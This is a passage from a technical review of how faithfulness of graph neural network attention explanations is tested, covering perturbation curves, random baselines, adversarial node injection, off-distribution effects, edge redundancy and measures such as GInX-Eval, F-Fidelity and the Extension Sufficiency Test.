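Several seeds are necessary for a claim about a type of model, such as "GAT's attention is faithful on this dataset", but a claim about one deployed model needs only that model, with uncertainty from the random shuffles and the choice of nodes. Measuring how many of the top 10% of edges two seeds share is also useful, because two models can have identical slopes but rank different edges highest. Formal tests are still uncommon in this area. In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues criticise causal explanation methods for graph models for lacking rigorous statistical testing.

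### Reading the pair of curves

With these controls, a pair of curves has a limited number of likely explanations:

| Positive curve | Negative curve | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Flat | The model depends more on high-weight edges, or the ranking follows degree | Inverse-degree order and shuffling within neighbourhoods |
| Steep | Steep | The model is fragile and the ranking is uninformative | Random order |
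| Flat | Flat | The model barely uses its edges, the edges can replace one another, or every node gets the same label | Ranking by measured effect, and how many classes the model predicts |
| Flat | Steep | The ranking is nearly reversed, perhaps because low-weight edges carry large messages | Weight times message length |
| Rising | Any | High-weight edges were causing errors | The base set, and how many original predictions survive |
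| Any | Rising | Low-weight edges were causing errors | The base set, and how many original predictions survive |

It makes sense to try a second way of combining heads and layers, such as the path-based scores of Shin and colleagues, before attributing a poor result to the attention weights.

If the base set consists of predictions that are correct at r = 0, retention starts at 1 and cannot rise. A curve that rises from the start therefore means either that the measure is ordinary accuracy or that the base set comes from a different graph.

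### High-weight neighbours in a hypergraph model

Two studies from 2026 include a random baseline. In one, *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. The model applies a separate learned function to each feature and sums the results over a node's neighbours, using GAT-style weights that it pushes towards zero for most neighbours. After training, the researchers removed the neighbours with the largest weights, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. They repeated this with randomly chosen neighbours.

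On NTU2012, a dataset of 2,012 three-dimensional objects in 67 categories, the average results over ten runs were

| Neighbours removed | Fall, highest weights | Fall, random | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 12.2 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 9.7 | 0.0143 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 3.0 | 0.0259 |
| 20 | 0.0419 | 0.0248 | 1.7 | 0.0171 |

The ratio is largest, at 12.2, when one neighbour is removed, but this compares a fall of about half a percentage point with almost no fall. The difference is largest when ten are removed. Even removing the top 20 neighbours lowers the score by only 4 points, whereas removing the top 20% of features lowers it by 50. The model relies mostly on an object's own features, so removing its neighbours has little effect however they are ranked.

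Sparsity makes random removal an easy baseline to beat. For one object that Feng and colleagues examined, only 7 of 52 nodes in the neighbourhood had a weight above zero. Removing a neighbour with zero weight changes nothing, so about 87% of random choices would have no effect. Even if all seven neighbours mattered equally, removing one of them would do 7.4 times (52/7) as much damage on average as removing a neighbour at random. Much of the ratio of 12.2 may therefore come from knowing which neighbours have any weight, and less from ranking them by weight. Drawing the random neighbours only from those with non-zero weights would separate these two effects.

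On Pokec, a social network, the ratio was 1.8 for one neighbour and 1.0 for twenty, and no removal lowered the probability by more than 0.0016. About 79% of the nodes there have no neighbours to remove. The model barely uses the graph, so both curves are flat.

### The random baseline in a graph-safety benchmark

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods on 25 datasets for problems such as noise, unfairness and unreliable explanations. For eight of the methods, they also checked whether the edges that an explanation ranks highest affect the prediction more than random edges do. They masked the top 10% of the edges within two steps of each test node, and separately masked the other 90%. They used the two results to compute the characterization score, which combines Fid+ and Fid−, and subtracted the score for a random 10% of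 edges.

On a scale where a perfect score is 100, ranking edges by gradients beat random edges by 11.25 points on Cora and 3.40 on Citeseer for GAT. For GraphSAGE, which has no attention weights, the margins were 30.21 and 11.97. GAT's modest results aren't evidence against its attention weights, because the ranking didn't use them. The same procedure would work with an attention ranking.

Each score is an average over only five seeds, which limits what we can conclude. On Citeseer, GAT scores 3.40 with a standard deviation of 1.80, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 5.6, so its explanations there are probably slightly better than chance. GCN has a higher average, 5.43, but its standard deviation of 5.69 gives an interval of about −1.6 to 12.5, so we can't tell whether its explanations are better than chance.

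Distance from the target node may explain some of the advantage over random edges. Guo and colleagues score an edge by adding the gradients at its two ends. The target node's own features usually have a strong effect on its prediction, so edges touching it may rank high automatically, while many of the random edges are a step further away. Ranking edges by distance alone would be a better control than choosing them at random.

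The benchmark's noise tests, which the researchers ran to measure robustness, also provide a random-order result for GAT. The researchers deleted half the links at random from four graphs, without retraining, and GAT's accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on average. On graphs like these, a negative curve that stays flat up to r = 0.5 would be unremarkable, because almost any order of deletion would produce one.

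The benchmark scores and the hypergraph ratios measure different things, so comparing 11.25 with 12.2 would be meaningless. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that even when two measures are both called "faithfulness", an explanation can be highly faithful by one and unfaithful by the other.

### Hu and colleagues' curves on clean graphs

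Hu and colleagues ran the most direct published test of graph attention, and the slopes below come from the October 2024 preprint of their paper. They tested GAT, GATv2 and a graph transformer (GT), each with eight attention heads, on two Amazon product networks and two co-authorship networks. The networks have between 7,650 and 34,493 nodes, and the models trained on 10% of the nodes. The researchers write only that they ranked edges by attention value, so it is unclear how they combined the heads.

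The table gives the size of each slope on the clean graphs, with positive perturbation first and negative perturbation second:

| Model | Amazon-Photo | Amazon-CS | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.28 / 0.38 | 1.04 / 0.14 | 1.31 / 0.41 | 1.19 / 0.33 |
| GATv2 | 1.43 / 0.36 | 1.48 / 0.33 | 1.34 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.19 |
| GT | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.04 |

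The positive slope is steeper in all 12 cases, so deleting high-weight edges did more damage than deleting low-weight ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that all three models have some interpretability on clean graphs. They consider the transformer best under negative perturbation because its retention stayed above 0.95, and they consider GAT and GATv2 more sensitive to important edges.

It is hard to say whether the transformer's attention is better or worse than GAT's. On Amazon-Photo, the transformer's positive slope is 14 times its negative slope, compared with 3.3 times for GAT, but the difference between the two slopes is 0.34 for the transformer and 0.90 for GAT. If the curves are roughly straight, deleting the top half of the edges removes about 64% of GAT's correct predictions and only 18% of the transformer's. The transformer seems to depend much less on its edges, which would flatten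 its negative curve under any ranking. A random-order curve for each model would show how much of the flatness comes from this weaker dependence.

Hu and colleagues compare the positive and negative curves only with each other. Without an inverse-degree control, we can't tell from GAT's slopes of 1.28 and 0.38 whether attention ranks edges from important neighbours highest or merely ranks edges highest when they lead to low-degree nodes. The slopes are averages of five runs, but the paper doesn't report their spread.

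### The injection attack and stabilised attention

The researchers then attacked each graph by adding 20 nodes, joined to it by 20 random edges. They chose the new nodes' features through repeated small steps, each meant to do as much damage as possible. On Amazon-Photo, GAT's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24. This score equals accuracy because each node has exactly one label and the average is over all nodes.

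Their remedy is the stable replacement for attention described earlier, which they call Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI). With $w$ as the original weights, $\tilde{w}$ as the new ones and $y$ as the resulting predictions, training minimizes the average of

$$D(y_{\tilde{w}}, y_{w}) + \lambda_1 L(w, \tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} D(y_{\tilde{w}}, y_{\tilde{w}+\delta}) + \lambda_3 \max_{\rho} L(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w}+\rho)$$

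D measures how far two sets of predictions differ, and L measures how far two sets of weights differ on their largest entries. The first two terms keep the new model close to the original. The last two keep its predictions and top weights stable under small worst-case changes to the weights, written δ and ρ. The numbers $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the balance between the terms.

The slopes after the attack, again in absolute size, were

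| Model | Amazon-Photo | Amazon-CS | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.41 / 1.06 | 0.15 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.10 |
| GAT with FGAI | 1.15 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 1.29 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.09 |
| GATv2 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.58 / 0.40 | 0.89 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.12 |
| GATv2 with FGAI | 1.44 / 0.34 | 1.20 / 0.29 | 1.38 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.29 |
| GT | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
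| GT with FGAI | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.04 |

On Amazon-Photo, the negative perturbation curves of the original GAT and GATv2 had positive slopes after the attack, so the models did better as low-weight edges were removed. Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability.

### What the rising curve measures

GAT's slope of +1.06 is mathematically possible but hardly believable if the base set in the formal definition is the nodes the model classifies correctly on the attacked graph. Retention would then start at 1, and the steepest possible fitted line, from retentions of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, would have a slope of 1.14. For a slope of 1.06, fewer than 10% of the predictions could still be correct after the first deletion, and at least 94% would have to be correct again by r = 0.5.

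The results fit much better if the base set is the nodes that were correct before the attack. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.24, so at most 0.24/0.82, or 29%, of those nodes were still correct when deletion began. If the curve was roughly straight, a slope of 1.06 over the range from 0 to 0.5 means a rise of 0.53, from about 0.29 to 0.82. On the clean graph, GAT's negative slope of 0.38 means retention fell from 1 to about 0.81. On this reading, deleting the low-weight half of the edges brought the attacked model to almost the same retention as the clean model after the same deletion.

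The curve could also plot ordinary accuracy over all the test nodes, which would start at 0.24 and reach about 0.77. With either measure, the curve shows predictions recovering from the attack.

The obvious explanation for the recovery is that the harmful edges had low weights. Suppose an attacker adds an edge with a weight of 0.04 and a message of −10 to the five-edge node. The other weights shrink by 4%, so the output becomes

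$$0.96(0.275) + 0.04(-10) = -0.136$$

and the prediction flips from A to B. The new edge has the smallest weight, so negative perturbation deletes it first and restores the original output of 0.275. If class A is correct, the negative curve rises.

At this node, the attention weights explain the attacked model poorly, because the lowest-ranked edge decided the prediction. If we counted unchanged predictions instead of correct ones, the same deletion would lower the negative curve. Hu and colleagues are therefore probably right that attention explained the attacked GAT badly, but the evidence does not establish a "complete" loss. A small number of planted edges could make the curve rise even if the weights still ranked all the genuine edges well.

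This is probably only part of the explanation. If all the harmful edges had been in the lowest tenth, the recovery would have been complete at r = 0.1. Starting from 0.29, the slope would then be at most 1.02, and it would reach that value only if every prediction recovered and none failed later. The recovery was probably more gradual.

The damage is also surprisingly large. A fall from 0.82 to 0.24 means about 3,600 more test nodes got the wrong label. The paper describes GAT here as having one layer, in which 20 new edges could change the predictions of at most 20 existing nodes. Perhaps the model also had an output layer, or each new node had 20 edges. Without knowing how the damage spread, we can't be sure which deletions undid it.

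Deleting only the injected edges would be a direct check. If accuracy recovers, those edges caused the errors, and their positions in the ranking would show whether attention had missed them. Running both perturbation curves on the remaining edges would then test whether the weights were still informative about the genuine neighbours.

### Two flat curves from a model that may always give the same answer

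The tables of slopes also show that a flat negative curve can be misleading when the positive curve is flat too. Hu and colleagues compared FGAI with adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs. On Amazon-CS, the adversarially trained transformer had slopes of 0.0000 in both directions. Its F1 score was 0.3744 both before and after the attack, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over five runs. The ordinary transformer scored 0.86 on the same clean graph.

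A model that gives every node the same label would produce this pattern. If 37.44% of the test nodes belong to that class, its accuracy would always be 0.3744. No deletion or attack could change a prediction, and models trained from different seeds would get the same score if they all predicted the same class. It is much less likely that five separately trained models made varied predictions that didn't depend on the edges at all and still reached identical accuracy.

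This model gets the best possible result on the negative test, where the target is a slope of zero. The problem shows only in the flat positive curve and the low accuracy. Counting how many classes a model predicts takes seconds and should come before any perturbation test. In their tests on unbalanced data, Guo and colleagues similarly left out results for methods that had collapsed to predicting the majority classes.

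### Whether stabilised attention did better everywhere

Hu and colleagues state that after the attack, FGAI had a larger positive-perturbation slope than the original model on every dataset and a smaller negative-perturbation slope. By absolute size, the first claim holds in 11 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset. The exception is GAT on Coauthor-Physics, where the slope was 0.797 for FGAI and 0.805 for the original. The second claim holds in 8 of the 12 pairs. It fails for GAT on Coauthor-CS and for GATv2 on every dataset except Amazon-CS. Both claims hold in 7 pairs, including all four for the transformer.

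Some of these differences are too small to be evidence for or against FGAI. Its positive slope is only 0.012 higher for the transformer on Amazon-CS and 0.007 lower for GAT on Coauthor-Physics. The original models also varied widely between seeds after the attack. GATv2's F1 score on Amazon-Photo was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its average slope may combine models the attack ruined with others it only damaged.

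Like FGAI, adversarial training held up under attack. On Amazon-Photo, it kept GAT's F1 score at 0.82 after the attack, and the slopes were 1.13 and 0.39, close to the 1.10 and 0.33 measured before the attack. With GATv2, adversarial training had a higher F1 score than FGAI both before and after the attack.

The slopes do support the narrower claim that the curves are more stable under attack with FGAI. For all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the attack changed the size of both slopes less with FGAI than with the original attention. FGAI is trained for this stability, which follows partly from its predictions barely changing under attack. On Amazon-Photo, GAT with FGAI scored 0.87 before the attack and 0.86 after, so deletions had little damage to repair. But the curves sometimes changed even when the predictions were stable. On Amazon-CS, GAT with FGAI kept its F1 score at 0.82, while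 its positive slope fell from 1.03 to 0.63.

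## How off-distribution graphs and redundant edges distort the curves

A perturbation curve measures the importance of deleted edges by whether predictions change, which can mislead in two ways. Deleting edges that carried no useful evidence may still change a prediction because the reduced graph is unlike anything in the training data. A prediction may also stay the same after the model loses edges it was using, because other edges carry the same evidence.

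### Predictions that fail because the graph is strange

A graph is off-distribution for a model if it differs in kind from the graphs in the model's training data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use the MUTAG dataset to illustrate the problem. Many of its molecules are mutagenic, and the accepted explanation is a nitro group, which has only two bonds. Fid− tests whether the group is sufficient by running the model on those two bonds alone, but the model was trained only on whole molecules. A wrong answer might mean that the group is not sufficient, or only that the model cannot handle fragments.

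*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) examined how a GIN internally represented fragments that explain why a molecule is toxic. Their representations were closer to those of the non-toxic molecules, and the model labelled the fragments non-toxic.

In their clearest demonstration, the researchers used 2,000 synthetic graphs, each with small houses or small grids attached to a random base of 80 nodes. The model had to identify which of the two shapes a graph contained. The shapes account for about 6.5% of the edges, so deleting the other edges first leaves the shapes intact until most of the graph's edges are gone. Accuracy still fell during these deletions, but it stayed level when they fine-tuned the model on graphs reduced in the same way.

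With a perfect ranking, negative perturbation deletes the irrelevant edges first. Without fine-tuning, the negative curve still fell, and a reader would have concluded that the ranking was poor or the model was fragile.

The problem is probably milder for node classification on one large graph, where some nodes have few neighbours and others have many. In a citation graph, for example, a paper that has lost half its citations still resembles other papers in the training data. Consistent with this, deleting half the links at random barely lowered GAT's accuracy in Guo and colleagues' noise tests. Dropout on the attention weights also means that a GAT is trained with some messages missing.

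### Why comparing two orders does not cancel the problem

Comparing scores under a shared protocol may not remove the distortion. Feng and colleagues, whose fidelity formulas average over shuffled features, accept that distribution shift may affect their scores and use them only for such comparisons. The positive and negative runs likewise delete the same number of edges, but the distortion can still differ between them, because how far a graph is from the training distribution depends on which edges are missing as well as how many.

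A graph of six nodes in a ring, each linked to its own outer node, has 12 nodes and 12 links. Deleting the six outer links leaves six isolated nodes and an intact ring. Deleting the six ring links instead leaves six separate pairs, so no node is isolated but no path is longer than one link.

Suppose the training data contained no isolated nodes, and the model mislabels half the nodes that become isolated, even though their own features are enough to classify them. Suppose also that the model correctly labels any node with at least one neighbour. Deleting the outer links then lowers retention to 0.75, while deleting the ring links leaves it at 1. The 0.25 gap arises entirely because the model was not trained on isolated nodes.

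Uniform attention would produce this gap. Without self-loops, an outer link's two weights are 1 and 1/3, which sum to 1.33, while a ring link's two weights sum to 0.67. Positive perturbation therefore deletes the outer links first. High-weight edges tend to lead to nodes with few neighbours, so the positive run will generally isolate nodes sooner. The bias can also go the other way, because a model that depends on long paths might stay accurate when nodes are isolated but fail once the ring breaks.

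The two directions can differ for another reason in models that select their own explanatory subgraph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that distribution shift is especially severe for Fid+ in these models, because training never uses the part of the graph outside the explanation. An ordinary GAT isn't trained on either part by itself, so this asymmetry doesn't directly apply to it.

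The number of isolated nodes and the average number of neighbours at each removal fraction are easy to record. If these differ a lot between the two runs, the gap between the curves is hard to interpret. The control that shuffles weights within neighbourhoods avoids most of this problem.

### Retraining on the reduced graphs

If the model fails because reduced graphs are unfamiliar, fine-tuning it on such graphs should help. At each removal fraction, GInX-Eval deletes the top-ranked edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the trained model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. A fall in accuracy then suggests that the deleted edges held information that the model cannot recover from what remains.

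On MUTAG, deleting 90% of the edges, starting with those in the accepted explanation, lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points without fine-tuning and by 18 with it. So roughly 7 of the 25 points came from damage that fine-tuning could repair.

Fine-tuning also changed how the explanation methods compared. Gradient-based methods and Occlusion, which measures the effect of removing parts of the input, had mostly beaten GNNExplainer on ordinary fidelity. After fine-tuning, they did worse than a random ranking on most datasets, while GNNExplainer did about as well as random or better.

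GInX-Eval needs ten fine-tunings per ranking. For GAT, each took between 28 and 291 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. With five seeds, one curve on the slowest dataset takes about four hours, and a pair takes eight. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend the method for validating other measures, not for routine use. Their plotted curves are for GIN. They left GAT out of the two synthetic datasets because its accuracy there was 0.43 and 0.51 on two-class problems, no better than guessing.

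Retraining works best with structural deletion. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by about a tenth when Amara and colleagues removed edges, but only by about a hundredth when they set the edge weights to zero. In their GAT layers, an edge weight only adds a term to the attention score, so an edge with a weight of zero still carries a message.

In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) train two new networks from scratch, one on only the top-ranked edges of each graph and the other on only the bottom-ranked edges, then test both on intact graphs. If the first network does well, the top edges were predictive, and if the second does well, the ranking missed predictive edges.

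Under this method, a network that performs badly supports no conclusion about the ranking, because poor optimization or the mismatch between reduced training graphs and intact test graphs could also explain the failure. This makes it harder to reject a ranking, but it avoids mistaking the effects of unfamiliar graphs for lost information.

Across five datasets, with GCN and GIN as the models, GNNExplainer performed about as well as assigning importance to edges arbitrarily. GInX-Eval ranks GNNExplainer among the better methods, but a method could rank that high and still be close to random, because in its tests random deletion reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the accepted explanation on nearly every dataset. Rezaei and colleagues also found that the best method changed with the dataset, the model and the share of edges kept, and they advise against using retraining as a general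 benchmark.

Their results also show how much nodes can contribute without any edges. On a 188-molecule version of MUTAG, a network trained on very few edges reached 65% accuracy when the isolated atoms stayed in the graph, but only 17% when the researchers removed them. The 65% came largely from the atoms' features, so it isn't evidence that the ranking is good. The 17% is oddly low, since guessing on a two-class problem should give about 50%. This suggests that the network learned something misleading from fragments, which is a good reason not to interpret such failures.

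### Whether a retrained model is still the one being explained

Retraining has a basic weakness as a test of faithfulness. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, carry the same evidence and the original model uses only A. The attention weights correctly rank A first, and deleting A makes the original model fail. But a model fine-tuned after the deletion can learn to use B instead, so its accuracy stays level and A wrongly appears not to have mattered to the original model.

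Rezaei and colleagues took the edges that one method had ranked highest for a GIN and trained both a GIN and a GCN on them. With 30% of the edges kept, the two models had very different accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the GCN could use features that the GIN did not. High accuracy after retraining therefore shows that some network can predict from those edges, but the original network may have relied on other edges.

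Zheng and colleagues reject retraining in their 2023 paper because an evaluator usually has to take the model as given. Amara and colleagues reply that without fine-tuning, the effects of lost information can't be separated from those of distribution shift. They start from the trained parameters rather than from scratch, which should keep the new model closer to the old one but doesn't guarantee that it uses the same edges.

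Deleting edges can also leak the class label. If an explanation method deletes different shapes from toxic and non-toxic molecules, a retrained model can learn to classify molecules by the shapes of the gaps. Rezaei and colleagues test on intact graphs partly to prevent this.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) accept the change of model because they want to know whether an explanation finds stable causes in the data. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they trained 11,200 models, some of them GATs. They penalized each guided model for sensitivity to nodes outside an explanation, then measured whether this improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, such as molecules of a different weight. If the original model relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would show the shortcut and score badly on this test.

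Fine-tuning creates a further problem for attention explanations because it changes the attention weights, so the test applies a ranking from the old weights to a model with new ones. Deleting random edges throughout the original training would avoid this mismatch, because the same model could be used for predictions, explanations and the test. Its attention might, however, differ from that of a GAT trained in the usual way.

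### Deleting less, and practising on random deletions

Robust Fidelity, the remedy in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, leaves the model unchanged and makes the deletions smaller. It removes a random share $\alpha^{+}$ of the explanation rather than all of it, repeats this many times, and averages the results. It does the same to the edges outside the explanation, with a share $\alpha^{-}$. With $\alpha^{+} = 0.5$, a two-bond explanation loses one bond at a time and the rest of the molecule stays intact. Setting both shares to 1 gives ordinary fidelity.

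The method needs no training, but each score takes many runs of the model. A large explanation can still lose many edges, and some models are unreliable even after small changes. The same group raised both of these objections a year later in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), which proposed combining random deletion with a single round of fine-tuning.

F-Fidelity first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements randomly masked. It then never removes more than that share during the test. If an input has n elements and the explanation has s of them, the shares become

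$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha^{+}_{orig}, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\left(\alpha^{-}_{orig}, \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right)$$

In a graph with 100 edges, 30 of them in the explanation, Robust Fidelity with both removal shares at 0.5 would remove 15 edges from the explanation or 35 from the rest. F-Fidelity with $\beta = 0.1$ removes 10 in either case, so its two scores reflect equal amounts of damage to the graph.

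The fine-tuning uses no explanation, so no information leaks from the ranking into the model, and one fine-tuned copy can be used to test any number of rankings. To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues degraded a good explanation method in controlled steps by adding random changes, so they knew the correct order of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures. Ordinary fidelity sometimes scored a completely random method above one that matched the accepted explanations. These experiments used images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect.

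A researcher could adapt the idea to attention curves by fine-tuning once with up to half the edges randomly deleted, then running both curves to r = 0.5. This would only partly solve the off-distribution problem. Randomly deleting half the edges isolates a node with four incoming edges about one time in 16, whereas deleting edges in ranked order may isolate it by r = 0.1 if all four rank near the top.

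### When several edges carry the same evidence

Redundancy causes the opposite error by making important edges appear not to matter. Suppose a node has ten neighbours, and a one-layer model predicts class A if the weighted sum of their messages is positive. Nine neighbours each send +1 with weight 0.09, and the tenth sends −1 with weight 0.19. The weighted sum is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so the model predicts class A.

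Deleting any four edges leaves the prediction unchanged. In the worst case, all four come from the group of nine, and the output is (0.45 − 0.19) / 0.64 = 0.41. The prediction can't flip until seven of the nine are deleted. Both curves therefore stay flat up to r = 0.5 whatever the deletion order, even though the prediction depends completely on these neighbours.

Attention also ranks this node's edges badly. Softmax spreads weight over the nine similar neighbours, so each gets less than the one neighbour that opposes the prediction. The error shows when the test is extended to r = 0.7. Negative perturbation then deletes seven of the nine similar neighbours' edges and flips the prediction, while positive perturbation deletes the opposing edge and six of the nine, and the prediction stays at class A. But with 70% of the edges missing, it is harder to rule out that the results reflect how unlike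 the training data the graph has become.

Real graphs seem to contain many redundant edges. Amara and colleagues changed half of MUTAG's edges at random and still reached 85% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with about 91% on the full graphs. They suggest that many edges are redundant or correlated. Redundancy also explains why some of their curves stayed level for several steps and then dropped suddenly.

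If both curves are flat, deleting every edge can help find the cause. If the predictions stay the same, they don't need the edges. If they change, but stay the same when only half the edges are deleted in any order, this suggests that the edges are redundant. Since a graph with no edges is also very different from the training graphs, a second run should replace each neighbour with a random node from the same graph, which changes the evidence from the neighbours but keeps their number the same.

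### Either-or edges and edges that work only together

Edges interact when the effect of deleting one depends on which others remain, and redundancy is one kind of interaction. At one extreme is the either-or case, in which a model predicts class A if at least one of two edges is present. At the other is the both-needed case, in which it predicts class A only if both are present.

| Edges deleted | Either-or | Both needed |
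|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| First only | A | B |
| Second only | A | B |
| Both | B | B |

If either of two edges is enough to support the prediction, deleting one at a time suggests that neither matters, although deleting both changes the prediction. If both edges are needed, each appears to be responsible for the whole change, so adding their effects counts it twice.

A single number per edge cannot show whether the model needs both edges or only one of them. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages an edge's effect over every order in which the edges could be added, and it gives each edge one half in either case. An attention ranking has the same limitation because it only puts the two edges in order.

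The curves depend on where attention ranks the two edges. Suppose it ranks one first and the other last. If either edge is enough for the prediction, both curves stay flat up to r = 0.5. If the prediction needs both edges, both curves drop steeply, because each run immediately deletes a necessary edge. Two steep curves can therefore come from a ranking that puts one of two necessary edges last, as well as from a fragile model.

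When either of two subgraphs is enough to produce a prediction, the prediction also has two equally good minimal explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* notes more generally that more than one subgraph can let a model reproduce its prediction. If models trained with different seeds attend to different edges, each attention ranking may therefore be correct for its own model.

Interactions between edges are normal in deep graph models. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proved that a graph convolutional model's output can be locally linear in the edges only if the model has a single graph-convolution layer. With two layers, a message from two steps away crosses two edges, and its contribution depends on the product of their strengths. If that contribution is 0.2, deleting either edge removes all of it, so the separate effects add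 up to 0.4, but deleting both removes only 0.2. GATs have interactions even within one layer, because deleting an edge changes the weights of the others.

The computation needed to test edges jointly grows quickly. Ten neighbours form 45 pairs, which is manageable for one node, but the 119,043 edges of Amazon-Photo form about 7 billion. A practical compromise is to delete groups of similar neighbours, such as all those with the same predicted label. Some explanation methods have also begun to account for interactions between edges. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) presents one, though its experiments still measure success with Fid+ and Fid−.

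Methods that reduce the effect of off-distribution graphs can make redundant edges harder to detect. If the top five edges carry the same evidence and any one of them is enough, Robust Fidelity with $\alpha^{+} = 0.5$ never deletes all five, so it scores them as unimportant. Retraining also hides redundancy, because the new model can learn to use whichever of these edges remain.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree

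These choices about deletion are one reason different measures of faithfulness can produce different results. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) proved that changing only the permitted perturbations can move an explanation's score across the measure's whole range. They also ranked three models that select their own explanations: LECI, GSAT and CIGA. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the perturbations included swapping the rest of the graph for part of another graph, but LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84 when the researchers only deleted random edges. GSAT's score changed by more than its spread between seeds, though some of the other reversals they report are within the spread between seeds.

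This result applies directly to attention curves, so a claim that a GAT's attention is faithful needs to include a description of the deletions used to test it.

Azzolin and colleagues also proved that Fid+ and the corresponding Robust Fidelity score are unaffected by irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose a one-layer model's prediction for the first node in a chain depends only on the second. Deleting the edge between them changes the prediction as much as deleting the entire chain, so Fid+ gives the same score to an explanation with only that edge as to one with the whole chain. In an experiment with GSAT, expanding the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the Robust Fidelity score only from 18 to 21. A score computed by always deleting the same number of edges fell from 54 to 34.

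This problem affects a full positive curve less, because the curve falls later when irrelevant edges rank above the one that matters. The full curve is therefore worth plotting even when a paper reports Fid+ at a single explanation size.

A third theorem applies to injective graph networks, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Every edge within reach has some effect on the output of such a network, so the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole neighbourhood. GATs are generally not injective, because deleting a neighbour whose message equals the average changes nothing, but most of their edges also have some small effect. Counting changed labels leaves out these small effects.

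### Explanations that score well without explaining the model

An explanation can also pass a deletion test without showing what the model used. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied models in which an extractor reads the whole graph and selects a small piece as the explanation, and a classifier then predicts the label from that piece.

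In their main example, the label depends on whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are unrelated to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if red is at least as common and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only needs to check which colour it received. The model always predicts the right label, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

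The researchers trained models to hide their reasoning in this way. On the coloured graphs, the accuracy of GSAT was 99.1%, compared with 100% after normal training. They then checked how many of the misleading explanations each measure would reject, allowing 50 perturbations per graph. The results for GSAT, as percentages, were

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
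| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Digit images as graphs | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

Every explanation here was misleading, so an ideal measure would score 100. Some Fid− scores varied widely between seeds, but Fid+ was low throughout. The last column shows the researchers' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation, adds back many subsets of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction.

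EST can reject a faithful explanation when a subset changes the prediction only because the resulting graph is off-distribution. It also can't detect redundant edges in an explanation. After normal training, GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation for the sentences, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

Misleading explanations also arose when no one tried to produce them. SMGNN, a normally trained model, reached 98.9% accuracy on the coloured graphs and highlighted the green and violet nodes. EST rejected 87% of its explanations, while Fid− rejected 54% on average, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points between seeds.

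Part of this also applies to attention in graph classifiers. Deleting edges leaves the number of red and blue nodes unchanged, so no edge test can reveal that a model counts them. A GAT whose readout pools all the nodes could classify these graphs by counting nodes of each color, and both of its curves would be flat.

The hidden signal is harder to reproduce in a GAT, which has no separate extractor, but it is still possible in principle. For example, a two-layer GATv2 could label a node by whether it has at least as many red neighbours as blue ones. The first layer would compare how common the two colours are. The second would put nearly all its attention on a green neighbour if red is at least as common as blue, and on a violet neighbour otherwise. The model would predict "red" only if the green neighbour's message arrives.

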